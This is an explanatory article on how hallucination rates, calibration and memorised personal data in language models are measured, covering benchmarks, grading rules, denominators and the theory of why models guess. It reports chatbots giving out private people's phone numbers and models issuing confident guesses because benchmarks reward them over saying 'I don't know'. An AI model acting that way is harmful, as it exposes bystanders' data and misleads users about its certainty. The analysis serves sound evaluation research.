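# Measuring hallucination rates, confidence calibration and memorised personal data in large language models

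## What do the three measurements test?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chatbots built on such models. Three measurements help show whether a user can rely on a name, date or number in a chatbot's output, and where that detail came from. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's responses or claims that are wrong. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Tests of memorised personal data show whether someone can get a model to output private details from the text used to train it.

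The same answer can score well on one measurement and badly on another. For example, a chatbot that gives out a stranger's phone number correctly has made no factual error, but it harms the stranger because the number is correct.

### How a model produces text

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a phone number usually takes several. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is then a product, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write in this form:

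p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The probability that a model assigns to a piece of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. Suppose a user asks for the phone number of Ines Halvorsen, an invented private person whose number is 555-0142. The model assigns 0.9 to "555", then 0.8 to "01", then 0.3 to "42". The full number has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.22.

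A decoding method turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it outputs Ines's number every time if the correct token is the most likely one at every step. Sampling picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, and produces the number in about 22 runs out of 100. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens.

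The choice of decoding method can change a score even though the model stays the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from one third to certainty, depending on the question. The model averages 67% with sampling but scores 75% with greedy decoding, which always gives the right answer when the model's chance of giving it is above one half. Testers therefore have to report the decoding method, and the right one depends on the purpose. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), Luo, Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding to check whether a model completes a known passage with the true email address or phone number. They used sampling when they asked for lists of phone numbers in general, because they wanted variety.

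The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it assigns higher probability to the words that come next in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Most personal data enters at this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers then usually train the model on feedback from people or programs that rate its outputs, which makes highly rated outputs more likely. A tendency to answer "I don't know" comes largely from these later stages.

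A language model generates text without looking anything up, unless a developer connects it to a search engine or a database. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that has only gone through pretraining and has to complete the sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…". If that birthday is missing from the training data, the model may still produce a date, because a date normally follows those words. A model can learn the regularities of grammar from other sentences, but most people's phone numbers, like their birthdays, can't be worked out from anyone else's.

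### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by a source the model was told to use. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none abstained by declining to answer or asking for more context.

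Researchers disagree about the word "hallucination" and about what it covers. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the word to the Latin *hallucinari*, to wander in the mind, and to psychiatrists who used it for false perceptions without an external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that some critics object to the word on philosophical grounds, because a language model is indifferent to truth rather than misperceiving anything. They may well be right, but using another word would not change any error count.

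The dispute over what to count as true affects how many hallucinations researchers count. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while one who studies general knowledge might call it correct. The paper traces this disagreement to the term's history. Machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers studying summaries then used it for anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. The term later came to mean statements that are false about the world.

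A hallucination can be a failure of factuality, which is agreement with the world, or of faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied document. For example, a company directory might list Ines's number as 555-0142 even though she changed it to 555-0199 last week. A model told to answer from the directory is faithful but not factual if it gives the old number, and factual but not faithful if it gives the new one.

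Liu and colleagues propose that every test should state what it treats as the truth, which part of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. This seems the most useful proposal in the dispute, because it lets a reader see why two tests of one model disagree. Their definition of hallucination is narrower than common usage in one respect. It covers only claims that the chosen reference makes false, and claims that nobody can check are labelled "unknown". Many tests of summaries would also count uncheckable claims as errors.

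Researchers also disagree about how far hallucination is a problem of confidence. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as confident falsehoods, and some researchers treat the whole problem as one of confidence, because the model should have abstained when unsure. Liu and colleagues reply that a model that recognises its uncertainty avoids the false statement but still lacks the fact. For measurement, it is easier to count errors in one test and score confidence in another.

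### One phone number, four outcomes

Weather forecasters used calibration before it was applied to language models. Of all the days on which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70%. Similarly, of the answers a language model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. A single answer can't show whether a model is well calibrated. If the model gives Ines's number with 90% confidence and the number is wrong, that may be one of the 10% of answers expected to be wrong at that confidence level.

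Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that identifies a person, such as a name with an email address or phone number. A model has memorised specific training text if it has stored the text, can reproduce it and could not have inferred it. The last condition is needed because a model can sometimes infer PII from the prompt. If the prompt mentions that Ines's employer has the switchboard number 555-0100 and that she sits at extension 42, a model could produce 555-0142 without ever having processed her number in training. Luo and colleagues found similar real cases when they inspected the phone numbers that their models had completed correctly. Many of the prompts already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed by one or two.

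So the question about Ines has four possible outcomes, and each test records them differently.

| Output | Hallucination test | Calibration test | Memorisation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number, from training text | Correct | Supports high confidence | Memorised |
| True number, guessed from a pattern | Correct | Supports high confidence | Not memorised, though a simple count of matches would include it |
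| False number | Error | Counts against high confidence | No match for Ines |
| No number | Abstention | Usually no answer to score | No match, but the number may still be stored |

A hallucination test does not distinguish a memorised number from a correct guess. A memorisation test that only checks for matches scores a false number the same as a refusal, and it may count a correct guess as memorised. Calibration does not measure where the number came from or the harm in revealing it, so a model that gave out thousands of private numbers, all correct and each with 99% confidence, would score very well.

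A wrong number for Ines may still be somebody else's real number. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre*, reports that Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 from people trying to reach an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and other businesses. Where Fernando could confirm the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, a Google model, and in one case ChatGPT. Each answer was wrong about the business, but it is unclear whether the number was memorised from training data. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks the number may once have appeared on commercial web pages and entered the training data that way. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have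 made it up, since the digits they produce are not perfectly random and some combinations recur. Google also called it a possible hallucination. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, which fits Hernández-Orallo's explanation slightly better but hardly rules out Petrini's, because web pages can be removed.

The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records a similar, earlier mix-up, in which a user asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number.

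### What every test needs

To turn outcomes like these into a rate, a tester needs a sample of prompts, a source of truth, a grading rule, a denominator and a way to account for chance.

The prompts are a sample of the questions that the tester could have asked. A rate measured on people with their own web pages is a poor guide to the rate for people without them. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions even when there is only weak evidence that they differ across the wider population.

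To score errors or calibration, the tester needs Ines's actual number, with a date attached. The date matters because a chatbot can give real but outdated details, as ChatGPT did with an address and phone number when a reporter tried it for Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026). Scoring memorisation requires the training data instead. Luo and colleagues chose their models partly because the developers had trained them on mC4, a public collection of web text, so anyone can check whether it contained a given number. Developers of commercial chatbots seldom make that check possible. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST warns in draft guidance that web access during a test can contaminate the results, and a number the model found by searching is not evidence that it memorised the number in training.

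The tester needs a grading rule for unclear cases, such as whether "+1 555 0142" matches "555-0142", and whether one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, as it does for someone trying to phone Ines. Luo and colleagues counted a hit when the true string appeared unbroken anywhere in the output. The tester also needs a rule for hedged claims. Liu and colleagues advise against treating "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true".

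The hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose a tester asks a model for 100 people's phone numbers, and it abstains on 60, gives 28 true numbers and gives 12 false ones. The hallucination rate is 12% of all prompts, or 30% of the numbers given. Both figures are correct, but they are hard to interpret unless the tester states the denominator.

Another 100 people would have produced a somewhat different count by chance. For a proportion p measured on n independent questions, Miller gives the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, as √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate.

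With 12 errors in 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/100), or 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 5.6% to 18.4%. With 120 errors in 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.0 point and the interval runs from 10.0% to 14.0%. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so ten times as many questions make it about three times narrower. On 100 questions each, a model with 12 errors and another with 18 are too close to rank, because the interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the model with 18 errors to 16 points in favour of the model with 12. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question, which usually narrows the interval.

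The simple formula understates the uncertainty in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests with known true rates and found that the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in tests of 100 questions. The formula also fails at the extremes. If a model makes no errors in 100 questions, it gives an interval of zero width, as though the tester had proved that errors never happen. Bowyer and colleagues recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, a slightly longer formula that most statistical software includes. For 12 errors in 100 it gives 7.0% to 19.8%, and for no errors in 100 it gives 0% to 3.7%. The second case matters for memorised data, because a test may well find no hits.

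Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, and tests often break this assumption. Miller calculated standard errors for a mathematics test that asks each question in several languages. Answers to translations of the same question tend to be right or wrong together, and allowing for this made the standard error 1.9 times as large as the simple figure. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as large. If a tester asks for Ines's number in ten languages, all ten responses are about one person, and the interval should reflect the number of people.

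## How is a hallucination rate calculated from short factual questions?

The simplest hallucination tests use questions that each have one short, correct answer. The tester compares the model's responses with an answer key and counts the errors. Researchers call this a closed-book test when the model has no search engine and must rely on what it stored in training. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) covers only short answers because a long response can contain dozens of claims, and checking even one of them can be difficult. The paper leaves open whether a model that does well on short answers also writes accurate long ones.

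### Writing the questions

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question writers followed rules that made the answers easy to mark. Each question needed a single answer. For example, "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered correctly with "Chicago" or "the law firm Sidley & Austin", so the writer had to ask which city or which company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, and the writer had to link to a web page that supported it. A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions for which the two answers matched.

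As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues examined all 56 and attributed 15 to mistakes by the grader, 13 to mistakes by the third person and 28 to faults in the test. For example, a question about the year in which an exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had two right answers, 2014 and 2015. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. Those faults could explain much of the measured error of a model that gets 5% of the questions wrong, though they hardly matter for one that gets 60% wrong.

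The questions are deliberately hard. Writers tried each one on four OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one model answered wrongly. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, gave wrong answers to 60.8% of the remaining questions. Because of this selection, the figure does not estimate how often GPT-4o was wrong in everyday use.

SimpleQA quickly became a standard test, and other researchers then found more problems with it. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, report that 119 of the questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the test to 1,000 questions in several steps:

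- They allowed only one question per source page, which left 3,095.
- They removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664.
- They removed questions whose source websites restrict the use of their pages by AI companies, which left 1,855.
- They balanced the topics and types of answer, which left 1,218.
- They corrected or removed questions whose sources disagreed, which left 1,073.
- They dropped 73 more to keep the test difficult.

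When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This may have biased the test slightly against those models and their close relatives. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new test than on the old one, while the average across all models barely changed. But the Gemini models' scores also hardly changed, so the selection can't fully explain the drops.

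*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a closed-book test with questions that reflect the interests of many users. Its designers required Wikipedia to support every answer, so that a model had probably processed the fact in training. They too kept only the harder questions.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, generated the questions with a program built on GPT-5, which drew them from authoritative sources and then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. This method makes it easy to add questions, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may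 favour GPT-5 and related models.

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis says it removed questions that had become so easy they no longer distinguished between models, along with 600 that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1, but only because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

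### Marking the answers

A model grader, a language model that marks another model's answers, compares each response with the answer key. In SimpleQA, it grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer in the key is Wout Weghorst. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A response that names both players is incorrect, even if the model adds that it isn't sure about van Dijk.

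AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but have the wrong level of detail. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

Questions with numeric answers need a rule for how close an answer must be to count as correct. SimpleQA's original grader required a match to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues instead added acceptable ranges to the answer key. They allowed about 1% either way for most medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones, but still required an exact match for small counts. For example, a model's answer of 8,333 for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, where the key has 8,282, was graded wrong under the old rule and correct under the new one. The new ranges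 alone raised the overall score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

Hedged answers are harder to mark. Haas and colleagues count a response as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses. The instructions for AA-Omniscience's grader include a similar example, a response that says it is unclear who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the grader should mark the response as not attempted. The rule seems fair, but it leaves some false suggestions out of the error count, and a user might still act on them.

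The number of abstentions also depends on the model's instructions. Jackson and colleagues told models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI, which runs its own version of the repaired SimpleQA test, has told models since August 2026 that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. When Epoch AI asked the questions without instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. With the new instruction, the average share of questions declined across the retested models fell from 15% to under 1%.

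Epoch AI's instruction suits its purpose, since Epoch AI wants to know how many facts a model can recall and reports only the share of correct answers. The instruction would be a poor choice for measuring hallucination, because when a model almost never abstains, nearly every gap in its knowledge becomes an error.

### Five measures from the same counts

Suppose a grader marks *c* answers correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model abstains on *a* questions. The total is *N* = *c* + *p* + *i* + *a*. Testers use these counts to calculate at least five measures.

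The table applies them to two examples. The first is the invented test from the previous section, in which a model gave 28 true phone numbers and 12 false ones and abstained on 60. The second is Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting, which had the highest accuracy and net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page in early December 2026. An older Claude model may have answered some of the questions that Fable 5.2's safety filters blocked, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes for the earlier Fable 5.

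| Measure | Formula | Phone numbers | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 28% | 79% (published) |
| Errors over all questions | i / N | 12% | about 12% |
| Errors over attempted questions | i / (c + p + i) | 30% | about 13% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | 16 | 67 (published) |
| Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 17% | about 57% |

The approximate figures for Fable 5.2 come from its two published ones, an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up about 57% (12/21) of the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly. If the remaining 9% were all abstentions, it attempted 91% of the questions and got about 13% (12/91) of those wrong.

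The published figures are rounded, which affects the last row most. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 78.5% to 79.5% and its net score from 66.5 to 67.5, so its hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

The two models in the table give the same number of false answers per 100 questions, yet by Artificial Analysis' formula the rate for Fable 5.2 is more than three times as high. This is because the formula divides the number of false answers by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. The phone-number model abstained on 60 of its 72 such questions, and Fable 5.2 on no more than about 9 of its 21. The rate is therefore how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The share of Fable 5.2's answers on the test that are false is about 13%, but a reader could easily take its hallucination rate of 57% to mean that more than half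 of them are.

Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer needs the number of errors divided by the number of questions the model attempted, while a company estimating how many false answers its chatbot will give customers needs the number of errors divided by the number of all questions asked. Both rates apply only to questions about as hard as those in the test.

The choice of denominator can also change how two real models compare. In the results that Haas and colleagues published, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and answered 55.3% correctly. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and answered 19.2% correctly. Subtraction gives the share of wrong answers, and the three error rates follow:

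| Denominator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 44% | 16% |
| Attempted questions | 44% | 46% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 98% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4's error rate was about a third of Gemini's, slightly higher than Gemini's, or about a fifth of Gemini's, depending on the denominator.

Haas and colleagues ranked the models by F-score, a measure they took from Wei and colleagues. The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions, which equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of all questions and attempted questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of questions correctly and attempted 35.5%, so its F-score is 2 × 19.2 / (100 + 35.5), or 28.3%, against 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The F-score is useful for ranking models by how much they can recall, but it isn't a hallucination rate, and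 Wei and colleagues point out that it can favour guessing.

### How a model with little knowledge can score well

The lowest hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis lists for version 1.1 are 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium), 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (High) and 8% for LFM3-1.7B. LFM3-1.7B is a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, but its hallucination rate is far lower than that of Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test.

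A model can achieve a low hallucination rate without knowing much, because abstentions count in the denominator but not as errors. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. Its net score would also be 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, since only three scored above zero. The highest share of abstentions among the tested models was 58%.

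Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the test, reports that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 26%. Its accuracy was 16%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions (26% of the other 84%). GPT-5 (high) had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which implies wrong answers to about 49%. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58% of the answers that Claude 4.5 Haiku gave were wrong, compared with about 56% for GPT-5. A user who received an answer therefore had about the same reason to doubt it from either model, although GPT-5's published hallucination rate was three times as high. The advantage of Claude 4.5 Haiku was that it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers in total.

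Conversely, a highly accurate model can rank poorly on hallucination rate. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but only 15th for its non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is calculated only from the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and these become fewer and probably harder as the model improves. Fable 5.2's rate is based on about 630 of the 3,000 questions, while the rate of a model with 5% accuracy would be based on 2,850. The two rates cover largely different sets of questions, so they are a poor basis for ranking models.

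The measure is still useful because it shows whether a model tends to abstain when it lacks the answer, which neither accuracy nor the net score can show alone. Results from the two Gemini 4 models also suggest that large, capable models can have very low rates. But readers need the accuracy as well as the rate. They can then calculate the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly by multiplying the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly.

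Artificial Analysis uses both figures in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% and the non-hallucination rate makes up 5%. A program that always abstained would get all 5 points for not hallucinating and none for accuracy. Fable 5.2 would get about 2 points for not hallucinating and 8 for accuracy, for a total of about 10, so the weights give knowledge more influence.

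### Closed-book results from a developer

Developers also run these tests on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a closed-book test of Mythos 5.1 on the public AA-Omniscience questions. Its net score was 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. This was higher than the scores of all other Claude models except the older Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher, but within the error bars.

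Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, so its wrong answers must have increased slightly more than its right ones. In the net score, one more wrong answer cancels out one more right answer, but this may not be true for a user. Someone who checks every answer may prefer Mythos 5.1 because it gives more correct ones, while someone who can't check may be better off with Mythos 5, which abstains more.

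The error bars are wide because the public set is small. Each question adds 1, 0 or −1 to the net score, so the variance per question is the share of questions marked right or wrong minus the square of the net score (written as 0.57, not 57). If Anthropic used all 600 public questions from the 2025 version, the 95% interval is 57 plus or minus 4 to 7 points, depending on how often the model abstained. For Fable 5.2, on the 3,000 questions of version 1.1, the interval is 67 plus or minus about 2.4 points. The 10-point gap between the two models doesn't measure how much they improved, because Anthropic published the system card on 1 September 2026, a month before Artificial Analysis changed the questions.

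## Why do models guess, and how should a test score "I don't know"?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because pretraining produces models that fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible text, and because most tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model how large the penalty is.

The argument developed over three papers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved an early version of the statistical result for models that generate text without a prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that answer prompts and can abstain, and added the argument about tests. The 2026 paper in *Nature* added an experiment on four leading models.

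### Generating text is at least as hard as judging it

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that is bad at telling true statements from false ones will also generate errors, unless its probabilities differ from those of its training text in a particular way.

The sorting rule uses the model's own probabilities. Let V be the number of valid texts that the model could plausibly generate, and E the number of false ones. The rule labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this rule on a mixture. Half of the examples come from the same error-free source as the training data, and half are false texts picked at random. They then prove that:

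error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

- The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false text.
- The misclassification rate is the share of the mixture that the rule labels wrongly.
- V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ (delta) compares the model with the source of its training data. It is the difference between the total probability that each gives to the texts above the 1/E cut-off.

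The factor of 2 comes from the mixture, in which each false text has a share of 1/(2E). The rule wrongly accepts a false text only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice that share. When the rule wrongly rejects valid texts, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/E, so at most V/E in total. When δ is zero, the model and the source give the same total probability to texts below the cut-off, so the rest of the model's probability there must fall on false texts.

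The birthday of Ines Halvorsen, the invented person from the first section, shows how the terms combine. Suppose that text about Ines always gives her true birthday, but none of it reached the training data, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. It misclassifies only the valid half of the mixture, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

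Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the texts above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its fit to the training text. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This kind of calibration concerns how often the model generates certain texts, so a model with a large δ can still be right about 80% of the time when it writes "80% sure".

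The theorem is consistent with a model that always answers "I don't know" and so never makes an error. Vempala uses the δ term to explain this apparent contradiction in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk about the work. In the example, "I don't know" is a second valid response that never appears in the source text. The abstaining model gives this response all its probability, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero, where it rules nothing out.

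The theorem therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, and later training can break the condition it depends on. The 2025 paper describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala had also warned that their result does not prove hallucination is inevitable, although their paper's title suggests that it is.

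### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use the theorem to estimate how often a pretrained model will get arbitrary facts wrong, meaning facts that no pattern reveals, such as a birthday. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that generates whole sentences like this will produce mostly false ones.

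The estimate relies on a method devised by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a large sample to approximate the probability that the next item will be new. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training set concern people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people whose birthday is not in the training set. A pretrained model imitates the source, so it produces dates for these people too. Nearly all of those dates are wrong, so the model's error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%.

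The 20% is a share of all statements, including repeats, though Kalai and colleagues' phrase "fraction of training facts" can make this unclear. For example, training data might state Einstein's birthday 800 times and the birthdays of 200 other people once each. Almost all of the 201 people appear only once, but the rate used in the formula is 200/1,000, or 20%.

With s for this rate, N for the number of training examples and E for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the full result is:

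error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term allows for chance in the training sample and is large unless N is very large. If s is 20%, E is 364 and δ is 0, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.9% with a billion training examples, 7.7% with a million, and far below zero with 1,000.

The bound can't be made much higher, because Kalai and colleagues construct a model that nearly meets it. This model stores every answer in the training data. For other questions, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most s plus a small allowance for chance.

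The proof assumes that the training data has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that correct answers are random and unrelated to one another. It also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption is unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold. That seems right for users who ask about obscure people, but users who ask mainly about celebrities would probably get fewer errors.

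The theory fits some familiar observations but not others. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, and capitals appear many times in training data. Books and articles are also mentioned repeatedly, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also report that experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirmed the link between hallucinations and facts that appear once in training data. The theory therefore describes one cause of errors, probably an important one for private people's details, but it can't predict a chatbot's overall error rate.

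### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers could use the later stages of training to teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Right-or-wrong grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing an unknown birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point.

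Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades chatbot responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair response that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could still score lower than a false answer.

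Kalai and colleagues also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Response | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to make their best guess because only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%. The share of questions GPT-5-mini answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, which suggests that it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly.

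This comparison shows which model a leaderboard favours, but not how much current models guess because developers pursue high scores. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, provide more direct evidence that rewards affect guessing, though they studied rewards in training rather than leaderboards. They trained several versions of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics. Every version received one point for a right answer and none for an abstention, but the penalty for errors differed between versions.

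The version without a penalty almost never abstained, and 11.4% of its answers were wrong. A penalty of one point cut wrong answers by nearly half, to 6.25%, while correct answers fell only from about 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of ten points cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems.

### Choosing the penalty

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error. An answer with a probability p of being right earns, on average:

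p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than t likely to be right therefore sets t = L/(1 + L), which rearranges to:

L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. The best choice for the same model changes with the threshold:

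| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score for answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but this is a misprint. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

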